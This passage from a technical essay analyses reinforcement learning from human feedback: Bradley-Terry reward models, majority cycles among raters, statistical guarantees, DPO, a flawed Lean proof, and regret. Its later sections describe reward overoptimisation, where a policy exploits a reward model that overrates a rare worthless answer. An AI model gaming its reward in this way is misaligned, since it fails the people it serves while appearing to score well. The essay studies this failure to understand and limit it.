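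Suppose the reward model scores one answer a point above another. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the other. Training moves the gap towards the rater's choice, and the gradient with respect to the gap is equal in size to the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater rejected. That probability is 0.27 if the rater picked the higher-scoring answer and 0.73 if not. If every rater always prefers one answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best and developers have to cap the scores or stop training early.

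### Coherence by construction

A model that gives every answer a number must rank the answers to any one prompt completely and transitively. Ranking lotteries over answers by their average score also satisfies continuity and independence, by the easy direction of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

This argument does not depend on the data. It also holds for a network trained on coin flips, one trained on the raters' choices with every label reversed, and an untrained network with random weights. Under the procedure certificate defined earlier, a developer can therefore certify this step with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$ before hiring any raters.

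The argument depends on each answer having a single score. Suppose a developer trains three reward models and compares each pair of answers by majority vote. Each model's ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences can still form a cycle. Averaging the three scores would avoid this, because it gives each answer a single score.

### Three raters and a cycle

Three people rank the same three answers, and each of them is perfectly consistent.

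| Rater | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Rater 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Rater 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles, now called Condorcet cycles, in 1785.

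Suppose a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to these nine choices. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives a simple condition, which is that each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Answer A beats B two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time, which adds up to one, so

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = 1.$$

The same condition holds for B and for C. If the three scores were not all equal, the two terms for the highest-scoring answer would add up to more than one. The scores must therefore be equal, so the model predicts every comparison at 50%.

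The fitted preferences are coherent because the fit has discarded everything the raters said. Three people flipping coins would, on average, produce the same scores. Someone could detect this from the loss, but only if they knew what to compare it with. The loss is 0.693 per comparison, whereas a model that predicted the true probability of two-thirds for each pair would reach 0.637.

Unbalanced comparisons make the problem worse. Suppose nobody compares A with C. The model can then fit the remaining data perfectly by scoring A above B and B above C, each by $\ln 2$. The gaps add up, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. If the developer had left out the A-B comparison instead, B would have ranked first, and leaving out B-C would have put C first. Whoever chooses which pairs to compare can therefore choose the winner, and collecting more comparisons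 of the same pairs will never reveal this.

A single score loses information even when the comparisons contain no cycle. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label records which answer the rater preferred but not why. A rater might prefer an answer because it is accurate or because it is short, and the reward model has to combine accuracy and brevity into one score using only the labels.

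### How common cycles are

If each of three raters picks one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. With a very large panel, the probability of a cycle is 8.8%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses a random model of this general kind and finds that the probability of a cycle has a positive lower bound for three answers and rises with the number of answers. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers to one prompt, so under such assumptions some cycle is close to certain. But real raters mostly agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish, and this agreement makes cycles rarer than they would be if raters ranked at random.

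Measurements are harder to find. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for majority cycles in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams for language models, and found at least one in 51 of 57 subjects. The candidates were models, and the voters were performance measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. The search covered every set of three among six measures and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle. The result shows that cycles are easy to find when criteria conflict, but it doesn't measure how often they occur among human raters.

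The usual way of collecting comparisons hides cyclic preferences. A rater who ranks four answers from best to worst cannot express a cycle, even if the same rater would have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A when shown the pairs one at a time. If only one rater ranks the answers to each prompt, the data cannot reveal cycles in majority preference either. To measure how often cycles occur, a developer would have to take three answers to the same prompt and show each of the three pairs separately to several people.

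### Models that keep the cycle

One alternative is a general preference model, which takes two answers as input and outputs the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. It can represent a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 67% probability. But it provides no score to maximise, so the next stage of training needs a different goal.

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed one in 2023, called Nash learning from human feedback. It treats the choice of answers as a game in which two policies each produce an answer, and the policy whose answer the raters prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If some answer beats every other by majority, the equilibrium policy always gives it. Otherwise, leaving ties aside, the policy has to randomize among several answers. For the three raters above, it gives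 each answer a third of the time.

The two approaches can favour different answers. Suppose the majorities are unequal and each pair appears equally often in the data.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Fitted Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The Bradley-Terry model ranks A first, C second and B last, which reverses two of the three majority preferences. The equilibrium policy gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each, because C beats A, and B, the only answer that beats C, loses heavily to A. Each approach has a justification, since A has the highest average win rate against the other two answers, at 65%, while no single answer beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

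The equilibrium approach keeps the raters' information by giving up transitivity. Given only two options at a time, a system trained this way would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is the conflict between fidelity and coherence described earlier, and better optimisation cannot remove it.

A third option is to fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this and recovers the separate orderings behind choices that look cyclic in aggregate. It studies language models' choices, but the same idea suits a population of raters with different tastes. However, a developer can't tell from pair frequencies alone whether raters have different consistent orderings or are individually inconsistent. Identical people who each pick A over B, B over C and C over A with probability two-thirds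 would produce the same pair frequencies as the three consistent raters. Asking each person about all three pairs would separate the two cases, because the consistent raters would never cycle and the others would cycle a third of the time.

### What more data guarantees

Statisticians have also asked how close the scores that best fit the data come to the true ones. Zhu and colleagues gave an early answer for language-model training. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, and that raters choose with exactly the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula for some true weights.

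Let $g_i$ be the true score gap in comparison $i$ and $\hat g_i$ the fitted gap. When the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary, the bound of Zhu and colleagues holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat g_i - g_i)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}.$$

The left side is the typical error in a fitted gap. $L$ limits the size of the features, $B$ limits the size of the weights, and $C$ is a constant. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The bound includes $\gamma$ because near-unanimous choices give little information about the exact size of a gap, and raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 30 times looser. Since the theorem gives no value for $C$, it describes how fast the error shrinks but does not give a numerical bound that a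 developer could certify.

The average on the left includes only pairs like those that raters compared. If each answer has its own separate score, the comparisons have to link every answer to every other, directly or through a chain. If raters compare A only with B and C only with D, their choices give no information about how A compares with C. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking raters next about the pairs whose features the data covers worst. They also prove that always picking the answer with the highest fitted score can remain worse than the best choice by a fixed amount however large $n$ becomes, which matters for the next stage of training.

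Later work relaxes the assumption of known features. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the total squared error in the gaps when the developer picks the best-fitting function from a finite list of $N$ candidates with scores between 0 and 1. Its proof contains a slip: it multiplies by $2e$ where it should multiply by the square, $4e^2$. With that correction the bound is

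$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat g_i - g_i)^2 \le 4e^2 \ln(N/\delta).$$

For a million candidates, about 50,000 comparisons bring the typical error down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. If every possible setting of a network with a billion 16-bit weights counts as a candidate, the same guarantee would need about 33 trillion comparisons. Networks in practice learn from far fewer, so the counting argument is much too pessimistic, but showing that a bound is pessimistic does not certify a reward model.

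Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, treat deep networks directly. They bound how much worse the top-scored answer is, on average, than the truly best one. The bound shrinks as

$$N^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}},$$

where $N$ is now the number of comparisons, $d$ is the dimension of the input, $\beta$ measures how smooth the true reward is, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how rarely the best answer is in a near tie with another. With $d = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data when preferences are as clear as possible. Without any assumption of clarity, it takes about two million times as much. Numerical representations of text often have thousands of dimensions, which would make the bound useless unless the reward really depends on a small number of them. Still, the result gives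 a reason to expect what practitioners report, that clear comparisons are worth far more than close calls.

More comparisons reduce only some kinds of error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that must estimate parts of the situation it can't observe, and splits the error into sampling noise, mistakes in that estimate, and a bias from the penalty that keeps the fit stable. If the mistakes in the estimate don't shrink, extra comparisons eventually stop helping. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a standard error bound for new comparisons drawn from the same source as the training data, then adapts it by giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current outputs.

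All these results assume that a true reward function exists and that raters' choices depend on differences in it. Luo and colleagues allow formulas other than Bradley-Terry, including some with ties, but not cyclic majorities. The theorems therefore assume that the raters are coherent rather than proving it. For the three raters above, there are no true scores to recover. As the developer adds balanced comparisons from them, the fitted scores converge to equal values and the error bars shrink, even though the model is wrong about every pair.

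A developer can partly test the premise. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of choosing A over B and of choosing B over C must add up to the log-odds of choosing A over C. For the three raters, the log-odds are 0.69 for A over B and 0.69 for B over C, so they should be 1.39 for A over C, but they are −0.69.

### What the data cannot tell apart

Even when raters follow the formula, many reward functions fit their choices equally well. The likelihood depends only on the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 points to every answer to one prompt would not change it. Scores are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt. The network's scores still rank a poem for one user against a tax calculation for another, and that ranking is complete and transitive, but no rater's choice supports it. This does no harm if users decide which prompts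 arrive, but it could matter for an agent that can influence which situations it faces.

The size of a gap measures how reliably people agree, not how much they care. The gap is 4.6 points if 99% of raters prefer the answer with the comma in the right place, but only 0.2 if they split 55 to 45 on which of two medical treatments to recommend.

This affects choices between risks. Raters almost never compare lotteries, only definite answers, so the ranking of lotteries depends on the assumed formula. Suppose 99% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B for certain is worth the same as a lottery with an 8.1% chance of A and otherwise C. Under the Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, the chance of A must be 9.8%. The models also predict different shares preferring A to C, 99.3% and 99.5%, but a developer would need thousands of comparisons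 to tell these apart. Both models satisfy all four axioms and would pass any test of coherence.

Joar Skalse and colleagues mapped such ambiguities in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). For several kinds of data, they worked out which changes to a reward function leave the data unchanged, and which of those changes alter the behaviour that is optimal under that function. An ambiguity is dangerous if it alters this behaviour and harmless otherwise.

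Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a deeper problem in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). People's choices depend on what they want and on how they turn wants into choices. Someone who wants $r$ and chooses sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants $-r$ and reliably chooses the option they like less. In the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing the sign of every score and of the chooser's competence leaves each probability unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the perverse explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one, so favoring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. Inferring preferences from choices therefore also requires an assumption about human error. For example, if raters tend to pick longer answers, their choices alone don't show whether they value length or are misled by it.

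Researchers usually assume that people choose more or less well and in a stable way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of stability. Its example is someone who is still finding out which films they like while using a recommendation system. The system observes only their choices and has to infer the reward behind them.

They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may explore in any way, as long as its average shortfall against the best fixed choice tends to zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with the learner's current estimate of that option's reward, and these estimates converge to the true rewards.

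| What the observer wants to learn | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Conjectured |
| The probabilities of a noisy chooser with the same reward | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every option | Impossible | Possible |

Here "possible" means that some method's average error over time tends to zero, and "impossible" means that every method fails on some learner of that kind. For a no-regret learner with a single recurring choice, the observer can succeed simply by guessing that the learner cares only about whatever it chose last. This guess is a coherent utility function, and in the long run it nearly always picks out a best option. But it gives no information about how good the other options are. For example, a viewer who has settled on thrillers behaves the same way whether comedies are nearly as good or unbearable.

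The Boltzmann learner reveals more because it keeps making mistakes, and small mistakes are more common than large ones. An observer who knows how noisy the choices are and fixes the total of the rewards can infer each reward from how often the learner chooses each option. Reward models fitted to human comparisons rely on the same pattern of mistakes. If people chose perfectly, their comparisons would reveal which options they prefer but not by how much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' positive result therefore depends on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from the data.

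### The Lean certificate

As described earlier, Li's formalisation of reward learning in Lean assumes its central statement as an axiom, without proof, so it does not give this step the machine-checked guarantee it lacks. Under the axiom, a reward model's preference relation is complete and transitive if the model ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$ for every pair of lotteries $(p,q)$ on a list of recorded preferences. The list only has to be non-empty, a condition named "coverage" in the code, and free of direct reversals.

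Whether the statement is true depends on how the Lean code defines the model's preference relation. The code represents a reward model as a structure with two fields, a utility function and a relation called `pref`. By default, `pref` ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$ when $p$'s expected utility is at least as large as $q$'s. But a default is a convenience and not part of the structure's logical specification, as Kyle Miller explained in reply to a question from Fu (2025, *default values problem*). Anyone who builds a reward model can therefore supply a different relation, and the axiom covers that model too.

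If the programmer keeps the default, the statement is trivial, because any ranking by expected utility is complete and transitive regardless of the data. The list can even contain the cycle $(A,B)$, $(B,C)$, $(C,A)$. A model fits this cycle if $u(A) \ge u(B) \ge u(C) \ge u(A)$, so the three utilities must be equal, as in the example of the three raters. A utility function that is zero everywhere fits any list.

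The statement is false if the programmer replaces the default. One counterexample keeps the same three-pair list and has `pref` hold between all lotteries, except that B does not rank at least as high as A, C does not rank at least as high as B, and A does not rank at least as high as C. The list is not empty, contains no direct reversal, and agrees with the model on every pair. The relation is also complete. But it is not transitive, because A ranks at least as high as B and B ranks at least as high as C, while A does not rank at least as high as C.

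A false axiom is worse than a missing proof because anyone who imports it can combine it with this counterexample to derive a contradiction, then use the contradiction to prove anything in Lean, including the safety of any model. Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, and a customer who receives a certificate of this kind should ask for the list.

The same code has a related flaw in its worked example, which is meant to extract utilities from an investor's preferences among technology stocks. A comment gives sample results such as 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft, but the printed function that constructs the utilities is a placeholder that returns zero for every outcome. The stand-in for the investor treats every stock as at least as good as every other, which amounts to indifference between them all.

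The central statement is easy to repair, but doing so shows that it has little content. Miller suggests fixing a value by defining it separately instead of as a field. With `pref` defined that way, the axiom becomes a theorem that can be proved in a few lines without any data. To make the data matter, Li could require the model to rank $p$ strictly above $q$ whenever the list does, which is how the code's comment describes the pairs. No utility function could then fit a cycle. A developer can check whether any utility function fits a given list by solving a linear program for utilities that put each preferred lottery at least one unit ahead in expected utility. A solution would certify that the recorded choices are jointly consistent with expected utility. If no solution exists, the raters' choices are inconsistent with expected utility, which a Bradley-Terry fit conceals.

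## From the reward model to the trained model's choices

A policy trained by reinforcement learning depends on both the reward model's scores and the tendencies of the model that training started from. Because of those tendencies, even perfect training on perfectly coherent scores can produce a policy that makes incoherent choices.

### What ideal training produces

Write $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The starting model is usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. For each prompt, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

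$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy near the kinds of answer that the reward model can judge accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Most practical methods include a penalty of this kind, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

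The best policy has a simple formula. Fix one prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

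The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula by calculus and notes that the ideal policy still gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give. This kind of training therefore makes bad answers rarer but leaves them possible.

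Now compare two answers to the same prompt. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z$ and leaves

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = u(A) - u(B), \qquad u(y) = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \ln \pi_0(y).$$

If the policy gives one of these two answers, it gives A with probability $\sigma(u(A) - u(B))$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so within one prompt the ideal policy is coherent in the score-based sense. However, its utility function is the reward plus a bonus for answers the starting model was already likely to give, and that bonus can change between prompts.

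### The same options in other words

Suppose a prompt offers options A and B, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0 however the prompt is worded. The starting model picks A 10% of the time under one wording and 50% of the time under another. With $\beta = 0.5$, ideal training multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Under the first wording, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.82, so the trained model picks A 45% of the time. Under the second, it picks A 88% of the time.

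The majority choice therefore flips with the wording, although the reward model is consistent and the optimisation is perfect. A smaller $\beta$ makes the flip go away:

| $\beta$ | First wording (A starts at 10%) | Second wording (A starts at 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two wordings differ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in log-odds at every $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ only pushes both probabilities so close to one that the difference stops mattering. It also makes the policy rely more heavily on the reward model, including its mistakes.

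Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that, under this formula, the ideal policy favours the worse answer whenever the starting model's log-odds against the better one exceed the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Under the first wording, those log-odds are 2.2 and the reward gap divided by $\beta$ is 2, so the policy narrowly favours B. They stress that this is not a malfunction, because the policy balances reward and divergence exactly as the objective requires.

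The formula shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not tend to remove the dependence of a model's choices on wording. How strong this dependence is in real models is an empirical question, discussed later.

### Three questions and a cycle

An ideal policy cannot have cyclic preferences within one prompt. But an evaluator who tests transitivity uses at least three separate prompts, "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?". The policy can be coherent within each prompt and still choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

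Suppose that 80% of the time, the starting model picks the option named first. The reward model scores A at 0.2, B at 0.1 and C at 0 in every question, and $\beta$ is again 0.5.

| Question | Starting model | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A, 80% | A, 83% |
| B or C? | B, 80% | B, 83% |
| C or A? | C, 80% | C, 73% |

The reward model ranks A first and C last. The policy prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

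Larger gaps between scores would break the cycle, because the policy picks A over C most of the time once A's score exceeds C's by more than 0.69. But its probabilities would still fail the earlier log-odds check, which requires the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A to add up to zero. For the starting model they add up to 4.16. Training adds $(r_A - r_B)/\beta$, $(r_B - r_C)/\beta$ and $(r_C - r_A)/\beta$, which cancel whatever the rewards and $\beta$ are, so the total for the ideal policy is also 4.16.

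By this measure, ideal training passes on the starting model's incoherence in full. A reward model could offset it only by scoring the same option differently across questions in a pattern that exactly cancels the starting model's bias, and ordinary human comparisons would not teach it that pattern. (Asking each question in both orders would cancel a bias towards the first option, but not, say, one towards options that sound familiar in a particular pairing.) Any procedure certificate for this stage therefore has to include a claim about the starting model. The reward model is also unlikely to be as consistent as this example assumes, because it is coherent by construction only across answers to one prompt, not in how it scores "A" in reply to three different questions.

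### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same formula in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues observed that if every policy is the ideal policy for some reward function, developers can read that function off the policy and need not train a separate network to represent it. The implied reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

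up to a constant for each prompt. That constant, $\beta \ln Z$, would be very expensive to compute, but it cancels in the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only differences. DPO therefore fits the policy to the human comparisons by minimising

$$-\sum_i \ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i^+) - \hat r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

This is the reward-model loss from the previous stage with the implied reward in place of the network's score. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so every implied reward is zero and each comparison adds 0.693 to the loss. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one and gives more weight to pairs that the implied reward ranks wrongly.

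Rafailov and colleagues also show that two reward functions lead to the same ideal policy if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Adding 100 points to every answer to one prompt, which human comparisons can't rule out, therefore doesn't change the ideal policy.

With enough data in the right proportions and a network that can represent any policy, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, so its optimum depends on the starting model in the same way. In the wording example, 73% of raters would prefer A, and DPO matches this rate when its implied reward for A is just one point higher than for B. Under the first wording, DPO's ideal policy still picks A only 45% of the time, so it picks B more often even though its implied reward correctly ranks A higher.

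Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that DPO and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives in such cases. This does not follow for ideal training. If the data contain both directions of preference in their true proportions, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the policy $\pi^*$ derived above, whichever answer that policy favours. The two methods can still produce different policies for other reasons, such as limited data or a network that cannot represent $\pi^*$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses the case where the network is limited and gives an example with three answers in which DPO reverses the preference order and lowers the average reward.

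### Ranking accuracy after preference training

The formula describes ideal training. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) checked how close the models of that time came to it. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of human-compared answer pairs in which a model gave the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

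Most of the models tested had an accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. For one dataset where the split among raters was known, the paper also reports the accuracy that perfect training would have reached from the same kind of starting model. This ideal accuracy depends on $\beta$, so the table gives its median over a range of $\beta$ values.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal (median) | Accuracy adjusted for length | Ideal adjusted for length (median) |
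|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted figures are worse than chance, largely because of answer length. A model multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, so longer answers are less probable, but raters tend to prefer them. If each extra token has a probability of one half, an answer that is 20 tokens longer starts out about a million times less likely, a log-odds deficit of 13.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training on the preference of a 70% majority would add only 8.5 to the log-odds, so the longer answer would still be less likely.

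Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, three times each, on a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the Pythia run they present in most detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it ranked wrongly before DPO by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the model more strongly favored the better response in pairs it already ranked correctly.

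They also proved how far the loss must fall before a ranking flips. If the starting model's log-odds against the preferred answer are $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at most $-\ln \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.22 if the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer, as above, and to 0.03 if it is 50 tokens longer.

These results are more limited than the paper's title suggests. The training experiments used one dataset and models that are now old and small. The ideal may also be too demanding, since a small panel is often unanimous by chance, and the formula then requires near-certainty. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that ranking accuracy and the model's win rate (the share of its answers that a judge prefers to another model's) rose together only while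 the policy was close to its starting point. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising as the win rate fell. Poor ranking accuracy is also a failure of fidelity, not of coherence, because ranking answers by probability is coherent by construction, just as ranking them by score is.

Later researchers kept using ranking accuracy but qualified the finding. *AMaPO* (2025) uses it as its main tool for studying training, on the grounds that it predicts performance within a certain distance of the starting model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) trained models on full rankings of several answers. Every method it tried brought the models' orderings closer to the target ordering than they were before training, and the gains were especially clear for several of the smaller models. Preference training can evidently teach rankings to some extent, so the 2024 paper's title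 is too sweeping.

The influence of the starting model is better supported. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) applied the same DPO training to two versions of each model, one unchanged and one already fine-tuned on human-written responses. DPO moved the fine-tuned version's output away from human responses in all four combinations of model and dataset, but moved the unchanged version's output closer to them in three of the four.

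Yang and colleagues propose to correct the starting model's influence by adding a margin to the DPO loss. The margin is largest for answers to which the starting model assigned low probability. They prove that if the margin is big enough, the ideal policy correctly ranks every pair in the training data. The proof doesn't cover other pairs, and it assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, which rules out majority cycles. On Llama 3 8B, the method won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.9% for DPO, and the two were nearly equal on AlpacaEval 2. Those benchmarks measure answer quality, so they give no direct evidence about rankings.

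### Low average error, high regret

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward function is exactly right. A learned reward function contains errors, and a policy trained to score highly will shift toward answers that the reward model overrates.

Researchers measure the resulting damage as regret. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $y^*(x)$ is the best answer to prompt $x$, the regret of a policy is

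$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,r^*(x,y^*(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,r^*(x,y)\,\Big],$$

the average true reward that the policy gives up. A developer would like a guarantee that a reward model with a low average error leads to a policy with low regret, but in general there is none.

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer. Half the answers in the data are good, with a true reward of 1. Nearly all the rest are mediocre, with a true reward of 0.5. One in 10,000 is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but contains a phrase that causes the reward model to score it 10. The reward model scores every other answer correctly, so its average error over the data is only 0.001. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer will always give the worthless one, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

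A reward model with a small average error can still lead to large regret when a bad answer is rare in the data but the policy can produce it. Suppose some answer is worse than the best one by $G$ and makes up a share $p$ of the data. A reward model that is exact except for rating this answer just above the best has an average error of barely more than $pG$, but a policy that maximizes the model's reward has a regret of $G$. So for any positive limit a developer sets on average error, a reward model can meet the limit and still lead to a regret of $G$ if the bad answer is rare enough.

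Regret can be bounded if every answer is common enough in the data. Let $m$ be the share of the rarest answer to a prompt, and let the average error be at most $\varepsilon$. The errors on the best answer and on the one the policy picks then add up to at most $\varepsilon/m$, so the regret is at most $\varepsilon/m$. The previous paragraph shows that this bound cannot be improved. It allows a regret of 10 even in the three-answer example, and it is useless for language models because the share of any particular hundred-word answer is practically zero.

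A strong enough KL penalty helps in that example. Suppose the starting model gives each answer as often as that answer occurs in the data.

| $\beta$ | Worthless answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

Moderate training improves the policy slightly, and somewhat harder training ruins it. The average learned reward keeps rising from each row of the table to the next. The developer cannot see the last column, because it depends on the true reward.

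### When a bound does hold

More comparisons don't always solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible answers in which the policy of picking the highest fitted score has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons are collected. One way to understand the danger is that an answer raters saw once and happened to choose has won every comparison it was in, and its fitted score doesn't show how little evidence supports it.

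Their remedy is pessimism, in which the developer finds every set of reward weights reasonably consistent with the comparisons, scores each policy by the least favourable set, and picks the policy with the highest score. This penalises rarely compared answers because their rewards are more uncertain. In the four-answer case, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with high probability, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

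In general, the bound is the product of the estimation error described earlier and a factor that measures how well the comparisons cover the answers the best policy would give. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines a version of this factor as the reward model's error in comparing the target policy with a baseline, divided by its typical error on the data, with the ratio maximized over all the reward functions under consideration. The data need to cover only the target policy, not every bad answer, so this condition is far weaker than the one behind $\varepsilon/m$. The target policy also doesn't have to be the best one, because the bound compares the pessimistic policy with any other that the data cover well.

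The remaining conditions are harder to meet:

- Raters must follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some true reward, and that reward must belong to the family of functions that the developer is fitting.
- The scores must be bounded. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) warns that those of a neural reward model may not be.
- Good answers must appear in the comparisons. If the data contain only poor ones, as *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) explains, the reward model may not recognise a good answer when the policy produces it.

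Exact pessimism is also impractical for large networks. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts pessimism to DPO by training several policies and combining them into a cautious estimate of how far each answer beats a typical one in the data. Its bound holds if the estimate never exceeds the true value.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary KL penalty works as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near familiar answers. But *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that no penalty on the divergence between two policies' action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any such penalty, there is a decision problem, with a learned reward that correlates with the true one, in which some policy scores higher than the starting policy on the penalised objective but earns less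 true reward.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in a billion times and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million. Raising the answer's frequency to one in 10,000 increases the average score by 100, yet the policy hardly changes, with a divergence from the starting model of about 0.001. Capping the scores prevents this, as does any reward function whose extreme values are rare enough. How likely the problem is in practice depends on the course of training, since the optimiser has to find such answers first.

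### Regret and cycles

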